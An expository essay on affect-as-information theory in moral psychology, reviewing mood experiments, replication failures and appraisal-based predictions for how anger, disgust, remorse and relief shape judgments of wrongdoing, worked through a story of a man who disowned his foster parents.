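# Emotion as moral information: what anger, disgust, remorse and relief signal about wrongdoing

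## Feelings, emotions and judgments of wrongdoing

According to affect-as-information theory in social psychology, people use their feelings as evidence when making a judgment, unless they trace those feelings to an unrelated source. Applied to morality, the theory raises the question of what someone can learn about a possible wrong from the anger, disgust, remorse or relief that accompanies it.

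*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) takes an example of an everyday moral dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The poster described disowning his foster parents because they were pressing him and his wife to have children. Suppose a man says the same thing to a friend who has never met the foster parents and has only that one sentence and the man's voice to go on. He might sound angry, disgusted, remorseful or relieved, even though the facts are the same in each case.

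If the man sounds angry, he presumably thinks that his foster parents wronged him, and the friend may start to wonder what else they did. Disgust is harder to explain in a story about nagging, but something about his foster parents or their behavior evidently repels him. Remorse suggests that he thinks he went too far. Relief suggests that something bad is over, though that could be years of pressure or just his own dread of breaking with them. These are all guesses about how he sees what happened. The friend still needs some reason to think that the man's feelings bear on whether he actually did wrong.

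### Affect, emotion and appraisal

Affect is the umbrella term for states that feel good or bad, from faint unease to rage. Valence is whether a feeling is pleasant (positive) or unpleasant (negative). Of the man's four possible emotions, only relief has positive valence. People can easily mistake the valence of a feeling for the merit of whatever the feeling is about. Remorse is unpleasant, yet people often think better of a wrongdoer who feels it. A burglar who finds the alarm switched off feels relief, but the burglary is still wrong.

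An emotion involves more than valence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman who opens her fridge and finds spoiled food. She feels nauseous, her heart slows, she wrinkles her nose, she thinks about how to get rid of the food and she badly wants not to touch it. She also evaluates the food as bad in some way. Theorists disagree about whether the feeling, the motivation or the evaluation makes the episode an emotion. The evaluation matters most when using emotions as evidence, because it is the component that can be right or wrong about the world.

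Psychologists call the evaluation that produces an emotion an appraisal, a notion Magda Arnold introduced in 1960. The same event can frighten one person and leave another unmoved, so the emotion must depend on how each person interprets the event. Arnold proposed that people appraise a situation as good or bad, as present or absent, and as easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear then comes from appraising something as bad, not yet here and difficult to escape. Richard Lazarus later used a longer list that included whether anyone deserves blame or credit, which allowed appraisal theory to describe the moral emotions. In his scheme, guilt comes from appraising an event as relevant to one's goals, contrary to them, a moral transgression, and one's own fault. Remorse is similar enough to guilt that the same description works as a first approximation.

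Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, describes anger as a response to a loss or missing reward that the person attributes to someone else's action. The same loss produces sadness when nobody caused it. So if the man at dinner sounded sad about his foster parents, his friend would learn that he had lost something. If he sounded angry, the friend would also learn that he holds somebody responsible.

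The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emotion* (2018) recounts a long-running objection to the research behind such patterns. Much of the evidence consists of people's reports about their own emotions, and critics argue that these reports show what people think makes anger appropriate, which may not be what causes it. This is a problem for a causal theory, but less of a problem for the friend's inference, at least when the man names his emotion. If both of them take anger to be a response to wrongs, then a man who says he is angry with his foster parents lets his friend know that he thinks they wronged him, whatever caused the anger.

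### Why an emotion has an object and a mood does not

Philosophers call what an emotion is about its object, and since Anthony Kenny's work in 1963 they have distinguished the particular object from the formal object. The particular object is whatever the person is angry at or afraid of. The formal object is the property that the person implicitly ascribes to it by having that emotion. For fear the property is danger, and for anger, on a common view, it is a slight. The man is angry at his foster parents, or perhaps at the fact that they would not drop the subject, and his anger is fitting if they did slight him. The friend can therefore go wrong by misidentifying what the anger is about, or can identify it correctly and still be misled because the anger does not fit.

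Moods differ from emotions, and ordinary English reflects this. Schwarz points out that people are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. An emotion is always about something because it arises when someone appraises a particular situation in light of their goals. Emotions also start suddenly and do not last long, whereas a mood may build up gradually and persist at low intensity, with no identifiable event behind it. A person can therefore learn little more from a mood than that things in general are going well or badly.

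Some philosophers reject the claim that moods lack objects. Peter Goldie holds that a mood takes the whole world as its object, and Carolyn Price holds that moods have generic objects and make people watchful for particular ones. Goldie's view would make it easier to say when a mood is justified, since a gloomy mood could then be correct or incorrect about the world. But it would not help the friend much, because gloom about everything gives no reason to single out the treatment of two foster parents as wrong.

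### Integral and incidental feelings

Whatever a feeling is about, it also has a cause, which may be unrelated to what the person is judging. An integral feeling comes from the thing being judged. If the friend feels indignant on hearing how the man dropped the people who raised him, that indignation is integral to a judgment of what he did. An incidental feeling comes from something unrelated, such as the irritation the friend still feels on arriving after an hour in traffic.

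This distinction is independent of the one between emotions and moods. If the friend had arrived furious about a parking fine, the fury would be an emotion with a clear object, but it would still be incidental to anything the man did.

An integral feeling can still be inaccurate. Schwarz claims only that it gives people valid information about their own response to the target, which falls short of information about the target itself. The friend's indignation is good evidence that the story offends the friend. Whether it is also good evidence that the man did wrong depends on how reliably the friend's indignation responds to actual wrongs, which the definition of "integral" doesn't settle.

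A feeling's relevance also depends on the question it is supposed to help answer. Suppose the part of the story about the nagging makes the friend angry. That anger is integral to a judgment of the foster parents, but it bears only indirectly, through the man's excuse, on whether he should have cut them off.

### Wrongness, blame, punishment and character

A judgment of wrongdoing can concern the act, the person or the penalty, and an emotion can be relevant to one of these and irrelevant to the others. A good deal of research nevertheless treats them as one question. In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar (2013) define moral judgment as an evaluation of other people's actions and character. They add, as a rule of thumb, that such a judgment nearly always comes with a belief that someone should be rewarded or punished, if only through praise or gossip. This rule helps distinguish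 moral judgments from matters of taste, but it groups the act, the person and the penalty together.

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues for distinguishing between kinds of moral judgment. Researchers who say they measure moral judgment have asked whether a behavior is bad, wrong or forbidden, how much blame someone deserves and how immoral someone is. Malle criticizes them for seldom asking several of these questions about the same violation, and for often averaging the answers when they do. Malle proposes four classes (evaluations, norm judgments, wrongness judgments and blame judgments) and leaves out character and punishment as "almost moral judgments". A slightly different set is more useful for interpreting emotions: wrongness, blame, punishment and character.

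A judgment of wrongness concerns an act, typically an intentional one that violates a moral norm, and it depends on the reasons for the act. In Malle's example, it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. For the man at dinner, the issue is whether the pressure about children was reason enough to end the relationship.

Blame is directed at a person, and it can extend to things the person never intended. People assigning blame consider whether he caused the outcome, whether he meant to, and why. If he did not mean to, they consider whether he could and should have prevented it. If the man had only changed his phone number and forgotten to pass on the new one, his foster parents might have spent a year believing he had disowned them. Many people would blame him for that, even though it would be odd to say that he committed a morally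 wrong act of disowning them, since he never decided to do it.

Punishment concerns what should happen to him as a result, which between friends may be a sharp word or a cooler friendship. It depends on blame but doesn't automatically follow from it; the friend could blame him and still think that losing his family is penalty enough. A judgment of character infers from the episode what sort of person he is, and it can differ from the judgment of what he did. The friend might decide that he treated his foster parents wrongly but is a decent man, or that he was within his rights but is a cold one.

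Now suppose he sounds remorseful about cutting off his foster parents. Remorse that came later cannot improve the reasons he had at the time. If it bears on whether the act was wrong, it does so as a sign that the person who knows the facts best has come to think it was. It bears more directly on his character, because it suggests that he minds having hurt them, and on punishment, because there is less point in teaching him a lesson he has already learned. A friend who hears the remorse and concludes that the act "wasn't so bad" has let a kinder view of him soften their judgment of the act.

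Anger bears on a different part of the case, his reason for acting. If he was angry when he broke off contact, and had cause to be, the anger is a clue to that reason, which matters to both wrongness and blame. If he were still just as angry ten years later, that might count against his character, but it wouldn't change how justified the original decision was.

Some researchers ask none of these four questions directly. Saim and Jiang, for instance, have people rate how morally acceptable an act is on a scale from 1 to 7. In Malle's scheme, "acceptable" belongs with norm judgments, which concern what is permitted and usually apply to actions that nobody has taken yet. Malle suspects that people who are asked to rate how permissible a finished action is read the question as one about wrongness. So when an emotion changes an acceptability rating, it can be unclear which judgment has changed.

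### The judge, the onlooker and the actor

Some of the feelings described so far were the man's and others were his friend's, and the difference matters a great deal. The friend is the judge, who evaluates the act. The man is the actor, who did it. Someone else at the table who hears the story and grimaces is an onlooker, a third party who reacts to it.

The judge feels their own emotion directly but can mistake what caused it. They can infer other people's emotions only from faces, voices and words. The judge can misread these, and other people can fake them. The actor has an obvious motive to fake remorse.

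The emotions may also have different objects. Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999), in *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, separate the "other-critical" emotions of contempt, anger and disgust, which respond to what other people do, from shame, embarrassment and guilt, in which people assess themselves. Suppose the onlooker is angry after hearing the story. She is probably angry at the man, and her anger counts against him. When the man is angry, he is angry at his foster parents, and his anger counts in his favor, if it counts at all. The emotion and its valence are the same in both cases, but the implications for the man are opposite. This confusion is less likely with remorse, because only the actor can feel remorse for what he did. It can easily happen with relief, because the man may be relieved to be free of his foster parents and the onlooker may be relieved on his behalf.

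Affect-as-information theory began as an account of the judge's own feelings. Extending it to the feelings of the actor or an onlooker requires the further assumption that judges treat other people's feelings as evidence roughly as they treat their own.

### Autonomy violations and purity violations

Research on anger and disgust often classifies wrongs using a scheme from the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues. They analyzed how Hindu Indians explained the moral status of various actions and found that the explanations fell into three clusters, which they called the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. Each is based on a different view of what a person is. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and it is wrong to hurt people or infringe their rights and freedoms. In the ethics of community, a person holds a position in a family or larger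 group, and it is wrong to fail in the duties that go with it. In the ethics of divinity, a person carries something of God within, and it is wrong to defile that or disrespect what is sacred.

An autonomy violation is a wrong that consists in harm, unfairness or a breach of someone's rights. A breach of the ethics of divinity, usually called a purity violation, is a supposed wrong that consists in degrading or contaminating the body or soul. People disagree about whether such things are moral matters. Avramova and Inbar note that political conservatives are more inclined than liberals to see spiritual and bodily purity as a moral good.

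The man's story may involve all three ethics. His complaint is about autonomy, since he thinks that he and his wife should have decided whether to have children. His foster parents could appeal to community and answer that a son should not walk away from the people who took him in. If they believe that a marriage without children offends the natural order, their pressure on him also drew on the ethics of divinity from the start. Rozin and colleagues propose that anger typically goes with violations of autonomy, contempt with violations of community and disgust with violations of purity. If this is right, a friend who heard disgust in the man's voice would have a clue to the kind of wrong he thinks his foster parents did.

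## How the affect-as-information account works

The experiments behind affect-as-information theory were about how satisfied people say they are with their lives, not about wrongdoing. Norbert Schwarz, a German psychologist who spent 1980–81 at the University of Illinois, had noticed that his own life looked better on some days than on others, although nothing important had changed. Gerald Clore, who worked there, had done research suggesting that people come to like whoever is around when they feel good. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that this left Clore wondering why we don't all fall in love with the paymaster. Perhaps a feeling stops influencing a judgment once the person knows where it came from.

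### The strange room and the rainy day

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, they brought 61 undergraduates into a small, dark, soundproofed room and told them the study was about memory for sounds. They told some students that earlier participants had complained of feeling "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room, told others that it had made people feel "elated" and "kind of high", and told the rest nothing about its effects.

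The students listened to some short piano sequences and then had 25 minutes to wait before a recognition test. To fill the time, the experimenters asked them to help develop a questionnaire by describing a happy or a sad event from their lives in great detail. This was the real manipulation, and it put them in a good or bad mood. The questions that followed included one about how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale where 11 meant "very satisfied". A control group described no event and heard no story about the room. Schwarz reports these averages:

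| | Expected the room to make them tense | Heard nothing about the room | Expected the room to elate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described a happy event | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Described a sad event | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Described no event | – | 8.9 | – |

Among students who heard nothing about the room, those who had written about something sad were much less satisfied with their lives, with an average rating of 5.7. Those who could blame the room for their bad mood averaged 8.6, about the same as the control group. This is discounting, in which people give a feeling less weight when another cause explains it. Students who felt bad in a room they expected to cheer them up gave the lowest ratings, averaging 4.4. That pattern fits augmentation, in which people give a feeling more weight when it arises despite an opposing cause. However, the difference between 4.4 and 5.7 was not statistically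 significant, and with 61 students spread over seven conditions, each average comes from about nine people. The experiment is therefore decent evidence of discounting but only weak evidence of augmentation.

Schwarz and Clore worried that the procedure was artificial, so they repeated the study using the weather to vary mood. Interviewers pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 students and asked about their life satisfaction. They made some calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long gray spell and others several days into a new period of rain. In some calls the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In others the interviewer said outright that the study was about how weather affects mood. Students were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, but only if nobody had mentioned the weather. The interviewers didn't know that the question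 made a difference and reported only that people are "obviously" happier when the sun shines.

### Why selective memory is not enough

At the time, psychologists had another explanation of why moods affect judgments. In Gordon Bower's network model of memory (1981), each emotion is a node linked to ideas and events of the same valence. Sadness activates its node, activation spreads along the links, and sad memories come to mind more easily. Someone in a bad mood who thinks about life in general will therefore remember more of what has gone wrong and judge their life more negatively. On this view, mood affects judgment only by changing what the person remembers.

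Discounting is hard to explain with Bower's memory account, because blaming a room for a bad mood gives people no reason to remember happier things. Schwarz and Clore's design also favored Bower's account, since students who have just spent many minutes describing a sad event have sad material in mind whatever their mood. If those memories had lowered their ratings, the students should have rated their lives poorly whether or not they were told a story about the room. They didn't, so the feeling, rather than the memories, apparently lowered the ratings.

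Schwarz (1989), in *Feelings as information*, identifies another difference between the two explanations. If moods work through memory, thinking about a serious illness should affect judgments about illness more than judgments about anything else, because the topic and the mood both bring illness to mind. If people are consulting the feeling itself, the topic should hardly matter. Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read accounts of misfortunes and then estimate risks. Reading about cancer raised estimates of the risk of accidents and divorce as much as estimates of the risk of cancer. Schwarz and Clore (2007), in *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences*, add that several researchers have found moods affecting evaluations without any sign of affecting recall. Memory may still contribute sometimes. Happy people do tend to recall happier events from their own lives, but those events probably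 also made them happy at the time, so a match between the two moods may be what aids recall.

In both 1983 experiments, discounting appeared only for bad moods. Schwarz and Clore's first explanation was that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so only a bad mood needs explaining. If so, an unexplained bad mood should distract people from other tasks. Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack (1990) tested this by giving happy and sad people strong or weak arguments. Contrary to the prediction, only the sad participants thought the arguments through. Schwarz then proposed that a bad mood signals a problem and prompts careful thinking, including the thinking about causes that discounting requires.

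The averages suggest a simpler explanation. Students who described a happy event and heard nothing about the room scored 8.6, slightly below the control group's 8.9. The good mood had not raised their satisfaction, so they had no effect to discount. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, observes a similar pattern in the telephone study, where rainy days lowered people's satisfaction but sunny days did not raise it.

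### What decides how much a feeling counts

Schwarz later stated the theory as a set of postulates. The first is that people treat their feelings as a source of information. Another is that they usually take a feeling to be about whatever they are focusing on at the time. A person has only one stream of experience, in which it is hard to tell a reaction to the matter at hand from a leftover mood. The friend who arrives at dinner irritated by an hour in traffic, and then hears how the man disowned his foster parents, will tend to experience the irritation as a reaction to the story. The friend doesn't have to consciously think "his behavior is what irritates me" for this to happen. People rely on the feeling by default, and it takes thought to stop.

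How much the feeling counts then depends on its informational value, which is how informative the person thinks it is about the question at hand. Discounting lowers this value and augmentation raises it. Schwarz, Servay and Kumpf (1985) produced both effects using a frightening message and a pill. The message had no effect on the attitudes of people who thought the pill had arousing side effects, and a larger effect on people who expected it to calm them. Avnet and Pham (2004) changed informational value more directly by priming some participants to trust their feelings and others to distrust them. Moods had more influence on the evaluations of the trusting group.

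Schwarz also assumes that a change in feeling is more informative than a steady feeling. If the friend is irritable every evening, tonight's irritation is weak evidence about the man. Few researchers have tested this, because almost every experiment changes how people feel, and so has no steady feeling to compare with the change.

People may trust a feeling and still consider it irrelevant to the judgment they are making. Pham (1998) found that moods had more influence when people were considering whether an activity would be fun than whether it would be useful. Raghunathan and Pham (1999) found that moods affected decisions people made for themselves more than decisions they made for others, who might feel differently. Whether people find a feeling relevant to a moral judgment may therefore depend on what they think a moral judgment is. Someone who regards it as a report of their own reaction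 has more reason to consult their feelings than someone who is trying to work out how a court would rule.

How much people rely on a feeling also depends on what else they know. Experts rely on their moods less, presumably because they have better information ready and can more easily tell when a feeling is irrelevant. People under time pressure rely on their moods more (Siemer and Reisenzein, 1998), since they have less time to look for other evidence or ask where the feeling came from.

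Feelings affect how people think as well as what they conclude. According to Schwarz, people in a sad mood pay more attention to details about an individual, while people in a happy mood rely more on stereotypes. A bad mood could therefore make the friend think worse of the man but also listen more closely to his reasons, which could have the opposite effect.

### The same mood, opposite conclusions

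What a feeling implies depends on the question someone uses it to answer. Leonard Martin and colleagues (1993) put people in happy or sad moods, asked them to list birds and let them decide when to stop. Some were told to ask themselves whether they were satisfied with what they had done. The happy people in this group concluded that they were, and stopped sooner than the sad people. Others were told to ask themselves whether they were enjoying the task, and in that group the happy people kept going longer.

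In a later study by Martin and colleagues (1997), happy readers rated a sad story less favorably than sad readers did, apparently because a sad story that leaves its reader cheerful has failed. Martin concluded that a mood carries no information of its own and that a good mood can convey something bad about its target. Schwarz and Clore interpret the result differently. They think the good mood still conveyed something positive, that the story was pleasant, but that pleasantness is a defect in a sad story, as sweetness is in a salty snack. Both interpretations fit the data, and both imply that a feeling's valence alone is not enough to predict its effect on a judgment.

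A mood can also push a judgment in the opposite direction when people try to correct for it. An interviewer who blames her bad mood entirely on something that happened that morning may discount a reaction that the candidate partly caused, and end up too generous. Psychologists call this overcorrection, and Schwarz expects it mainly when people have little other information. The students in the strange room knew a great deal about their own lives, so they could dismiss the feeling and use that knowledge instead, and their ratings matched the control group's. People without such knowledge can only guess how much the feeling has affected their judgment, and they tend to adjust too far.

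The source of a mood can also affect judgments by serving as a standard of comparison. Schwarz and colleagues (1987) interviewed students in a very pleasant or a very unpleasant room. Students in the unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their housing, presumably because even a modest dorm room seemed luxurious by comparison.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of a weighted average makes it easier to keep these effects apart. The following is an illustration and not Schwarz's formula, since the theory does not specify how people combine feelings with facts. Suppose the friend rates how badly the man behaved, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The facts of the story by themselves suggest a 5, and they have a weight of 3. The friend's irritation suggests a 7 and has a weight of 1. The judgment is then

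(3 × 5 + 1 × 7) / (3 + 1) = 5.5.

If the friend remembers the traffic and discounts the irritation completely, its weight falls to 0 and the judgment returns to 5. Now suppose the friend is a family mediator who has heard many such stories, so the facts have a weight of 9. The irritation is as strong as before and still has a weight of 1, but the judgment is now (9 × 5 + 1 × 7) / 10 = 5.2. Expertise has removed most of the irritation's effect without the friend noticing the irritation.

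Augmentation would raise the weight of the feeling. If the friend had arrived from a relaxing holiday and still felt irritated by the story, the irritation might have a weight of 2, for a judgment of 5.8. Overcorrection instead adjusts the judgment itself. A friend who reaches a judgment of 5.5, suspects that the traffic added a whole point and subtracts it will end up at 4.5, below what the facts support. Changing the question, as in Martin's experiments, alters the score that the feeling suggests and can leave its weight unchanged.

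The example also shows why small effects are hard to interpret when experimenters see only the final rating, as they usually do. A shift from 5 to 5.2 could mean that the judge gave the feeling little weight, or that the feeling suggested a score close to the one the facts already implied.

### Why a named emotion has less reach than a mood

Moods have no obvious cause, so people easily mistake them for reactions to whatever they are judging. Someone who is furious about a parking fine is less likely to mistake that fury for a reaction to a friend's story. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may distort unrelated judgments most after it has faded into an irritable mood.

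Naming an emotion can be enough to stop it from affecting unrelated judgments. Keltner, Locke and Audrain (1993) asked people in a bad mood to label their current feelings with specific emotion words. This eliminated the mood's effect on unrelated judgments as effectively as a standard misattribution procedure did. To decide whether "angry" or "disappointed" is the right word, people have to think about what happened to them, and that reminds them where the feeling came from. Researchers often check that they have induced an emotion by having participants rate how angry, sad or disgusted they feel. If they ask before the judgment, the check may remove the effect they are looking for.

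When an emotion influences a judgment, it provides more specific information than a mood does, because each emotion involves a particular appraisal. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Lerner and colleagues (2003) had participants in a national survey focus on either their fear or their anger about the attacks. Focusing on fear increased their estimates of risk and the precautions they planned to take, while focusing on anger reduced both. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so valence alone could not explain the difference. Raghunathan and Pham found a similar contrast between sad people, who preferred high-risk, high-reward gambles, and anxious people, who preferred low-risk, low-reward ones. The theory's separate predictions about anger, disgust, remorse and relief are also based on appraisals.

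### Forgas and Slovic

Joseph Forgas accepts that people sometimes consult their feelings, but his affect infusion model limits this to quick, low-effort judgments. When people think harder, he argues, moods affect them as Bower proposed, by bringing matching thoughts and memories to mind. The more someone has to work out an answer, the more their mood can influence it. If feelings serve as information, by contrast, their influence should shrink as people think harder about the source of their feelings and what else they know.

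Time pressure strengthens the effects of mood, which supports Schwarz's account but doesn't refute Forgas's, because his model also allows hurried people to use their feelings as a shortcut. Since Forgas's model predicts mood effects from both quick and careful thinking, it is hard to test unless researchers first establish which kind people are using. Discounting is a more useful test, because a mood that works by selecting memories should keep its influence even when people learn that the mood has an irrelevant cause.

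Forgas also objects that affect can guide judgment "only" through "mistaken inferences", which would make relying on it a poor strategy. Schwarz replies that this confuses the experiments with the theory. Experimenters induce incidental feelings, such as a bad mood from an unrelated memory, to vary the feeling without changing the thing being judged. Outside the laboratory, many feelings do come from the thing being judged, and a person who ignored them would lose information, even if such feelings are sometimes inaccurate too.

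Paul Slovic and colleagues (2002) proposed an "affect heuristic" for these integral feelings, in which people evaluate something by consulting the good or bad feeling it evokes. Slovic's group considered this a different process from being swayed by an unrelated mood. Schwarz thinks there is one process, in which people use whatever feeling they have and may be right or wrong about its source. He adds that integral feelings are very difficult to study, because whatever causes the feeling also gives the person a reason for the judgment. If the friend hears that the foster parents had nursed the man through a long illness, the friend will feel more indignant and will also have a new fact to hold against him. Either the indignation or the new fact could make the friend's judgment harsher.

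Researchers can separate the two by changing how informative people think the feeling is while keeping the facts the same. *Feelings as information: Implications for affective influences on information processing* requires this step in any test of the model and concludes that many findings are ambiguous because researchers left it out. A study that makes people disgusted and finds harsher moral judgments shows that disgust affects moral judgment, but not that people used the disgust as evidence.

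### Failures to reproduce the original effects

Discounting can remove an effect of weather or mood on life satisfaction only if that effect exists, and later researchers have had trouble finding one. Lucas and Lawless (2013) analyzed survey answers from about one million Americans and found no effect of the day's weather. Days that were unseasonable or differed from the recent weather had no larger effect. Simonsohn reports an effect of "basically zero" in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations. The economists who had matched that survey to weather records gave the effect more weight, comparing it to that of acquiring a mild disability. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a large Chinese study in which people were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days.

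There may be a small effect, but the one reported in 1983 was very large. Simonsohn puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. He also considers whether differences in method could explain why the surveys found so little. Schwarz and Clore had picked days when they expected the weather to affect people strongly, whereas the surveys used the whole year. But the rainy days that produced their result were not unusual, since they came several days into a rainy spell. The survey respondents had answered many other questions first and might already have attributed their mood to something else, but the Illinois students had been awake for hours before the phone rang. The Australian sample wasn't noisier either, since its answers varied slightly less than the students' had.

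Schwarz objected in a 2013 email to Simonsohn that the experiment was about what happens when people misattribute a mood, not about weather or life satisfaction, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. This is a fair point about the theory, but it does little to defend the experiment, which needed the weather to change people's moods. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, concludes that temperature, rain and humidity barely affect mood, although people firmly believe they do. *A Warm Heart and a Clear Head*, with 605 participants in three studies, found that pleasant weather went with better moods among people who spent more time outside, but only in spring. That might have helped to explain better moods on Schwarz and Clore's sunny days, but the effect they found came from the rainy days.

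Schwarz and Clore replied to Simonsohn in *Evaluating Psychological Research Requires More Than Attention to the N* (2016), which discusses, among other issues, how closely weather and mood are related and how intense the moods were. Simonsohn does not claim that the failures refute affect-as-information theory. The surveys could not have tested discounting, because nobody drew some respondents' attention to the weather and left others to overlook it.

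A more serious problem is that Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, found little consistent effect of mood on reported life satisfaction. They ran nine studies, with larger samples than the early experiments. The weak effect of weather on mood cannot explain this result, because experimenters can induce moods by other means.

Schwarz originally chose to study life satisfaction because so many facts are relevant to it that, he argued, people simplify the task by asking themselves how they feel. A defender of the theory could explain a small effect of feelings in nearly the opposite way, by replying that people know a lot about their own lives and that feelings should count for little when other information is plentiful. If plentiful information can explain both a large effect and a small one, the theory needs an independent way of predicting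 when people will rely on their feelings. Part of the answer may be that people differ. *Understanding short term variability in life satisfaction*, which followed 536 women for two weeks, starts from the idea that current emotions affect some people's life satisfaction but not others'. Averaging across both groups would hide a real effect in the first.

The failures therefore most weaken the claim that passing moods strongly distort how people rate their lives. Discounting has somewhat broader support, since Schwarz and Clore cite conceptual replications by several other teams, including work on labeling emotions and on time pressure. However, those they list all date from 1985 to 1998, and the later failures are a reason for caution about how large the effects are. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* sampled people's experiences in daily life and found that satisfaction moved with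 current feelings, as the theory predicts, but could not rule out that something else was causing both. If the theory is right about rival information, a feeling should matter more to someone who knows very little about the case, such as a friend who has heard one sentence about a family of strangers.

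## What the account predicts for each of the four emotions

Affect-as-information theory must specify what information an emotion conveys before it can predict whether the emotion will make someone judge an act more harshly or more leniently. In the valence version, one of the theory's two main versions, a feeling conveys only that something is good or bad, while in the appraisal version it also conveys the appraisal behind it, such as "someone wronged me".

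### The valence version

Suppose the friend feels bad while thinking about how the man treated his foster parents, and takes the feeling as a reaction to what the man did. A bad feeling about an act suggests that the act is bad, so the friend judges it more wrong and blames the man more. By this reasoning, anger, disgust and remorse should make judgments harsher, and relief should make them milder.

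Horberg, Oveis and Keltner (2011), in *Emotions as Moral Amplifiers*, describe this possibility as a global belief that "things are bad", and argue against it. If it were right, neither the kind of unpleasant emotion nor the kind of wrong would matter. A disgusted judge and an equally upset angry judge would be equally hard on a tax cheat, and equally hard on someone who had done something revolting.

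### The appraisal version

Gerald Clore, Andrew Ortony and Allan Collins developed a model that sorts emotions by the appraisals behind them. *Emotion Categories*, a table of the model's emotion types, defines anger as reproach plus distress and remorse as shame plus distress. Reproach is disapproval of someone else's act and shame is disapproval of one's own, so anger and remorse both include the belief that somebody acted badly.

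Relief belongs to another branch of the model. It is pleasure that something undesirable did not happen, whether or not anyone's conduct was involved. *Reactions to Events* (2022) gives the example of someone who feels relieved on learning that a plane they missed has crashed. Disgust can also arise when nobody is at fault, as with spoiled food. Horberg and colleagues trace it to appraising something as impure.

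If judges use these appraisals as evidence, an angry judge should conclude that someone did wrong and deserves blame. A disgusted judge should be harsher only about acts that could seem contaminating. Horberg and colleagues call this domain specificity. They also predict emotion specificity, meaning that two equally unpleasant emotions will affect different judgments. For example, guilt, but not anger or disgust, may sharpen people's moral judgments of themselves.

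### Where the two versions disagree

The table below gives both sets of predictions for how wrong the act seems and how much people blame the actor. The predictions for anger are for a judge and an onlooker who are angry at the actor, and an actor who is angry at someone else. An asterisk marks a prediction that differs from the valence version's.

| Emotion | Who feels it | Valence version: wrongness and blame | Appraisal version: wrongness | Appraisal version: blame |
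|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Judge | Both higher | Higher | Higher |
| Anger | Onlooker | Both higher | Higher | Higher |
| Anger | Actor | Both higher | Lower* | Lower* |
| Disgust | Judge | Both higher | Higher only if the act could seem impure* | Little direct change* |
| Disgust | Onlooker | Both higher | Higher only if the act could seem impure* | Little direct change* |
| Disgust | Actor | Both higher | Higher if his own act disgusts him, lower if someone else does* | Little direct change* |
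| Remorse | Judge | Both higher | No change* | No change* |
| Remorse | Onlooker | Both higher | Higher if she regrets her part in the act | Lower, since she accepts some of it* |
| Remorse | Actor | Both higher | Higher | Higher for responsibility, lower for ill will* |
| Relief | Judge | Both lower | Little change* | Lower only if a feared harm did not happen* |
| Relief | Onlooker | Both lower | Depends on the threat* | Depends on the threat* |
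| Relief | Actor | Both lower | Lower if he escaped mistreatment, higher if he escaped detection* | Same as for wrongness* |

The two versions make identical predictions only about the anger of the judge and the onlooker, so an experiment showing that angry people condemn an act more harshly isn't evidence for one version over the other. Experiments on the actor's emotions would better test which version is right.

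If the man is remorseful, both versions predict that his act will seem more wrong. On the valence version, his bad feeling counts against what he did, while on the appraisal version, his remorse shows disapproval from the person who knows most about what happened. The versions differ on blame. Hareli and Hess, in *Apologies, forgiveness and the social perception of emotions*, argue that a wrongdoer's guilt shows that he knows he broke a norm and means not to do it again. Because guilt is painful, it can also seem like a punishment he has already begun to serve. So the man's remorse could increase blame by confirming that he was responsible, or reduce it by suggesting good character. The appraisal version does not settle which effect is larger.

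Relief is even less predictable, because its meaning depends on what the man was afraid of. If he dreaded another year of pressure about children, his relief makes cutting off contact look more like an escape. If he feared that his wife would find out what he said to his foster parents, his relief suggests he knew he had something to hide. The valence version predicts a milder judgment in both cases.

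### Reverse appraisal

Affect-as-information theory began with the feelings of the person making the judgment, but two-thirds of the table's rows are about other people's feelings. The friend has to work out what the man's anger means before using it as evidence.

An observer can work backward from an emotion to the appraisal that produced it, a process that Shlomo Hareli and Ursula Hess call reverse engineering and other psychologists call reverse appraisal. Hareli and Hess (2019) explain in *The Reverse Engineering of Emotions* that people have a "naïve" theory of which kinds of event cause which emotions. From someone's anger at an injustice, an observer can infer that the person sees the event as unjust, wants justice done and feels able to do something about it. Sadness at the same injustice would suggest that the person feels powerless. Observers can also infer what the person will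 probably do next and what they are like in general.

Hareli and Hess (2010) asked participants to imagine interviewing a job candidate who described a failure in a previous job. The candidate reported reacting with anger, sadness or no emotion. Participants rated the candidate's personality and how the candidate had appraised the failure. Their appraisal ratings statistically accounted for some of their impressions. For example, participants thought an unemotional candidate had found the failure less unpleasant and less contrary to norms, which helped explain why they rated that candidate as less warm and gentle. The result fits reverse appraisal, but because participants gave both sets of ratings, some may have formed an impression of the candidate first and then attributed appraisals to match.

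People also take shortcuts. Hareli and Hess suggest that someone who sees a stranger in a rage may conclude that the stranger is violent only because rage and violence have gone together before. Stereotypes can interfere as well. Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008) found that men who reacted to a failure at work with anger seemed to have higher status than men who reacted with sadness. Women gained no such advantage, because observers attributed a woman's anger to her personality instead of to what had happened.

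### Emotions as social information

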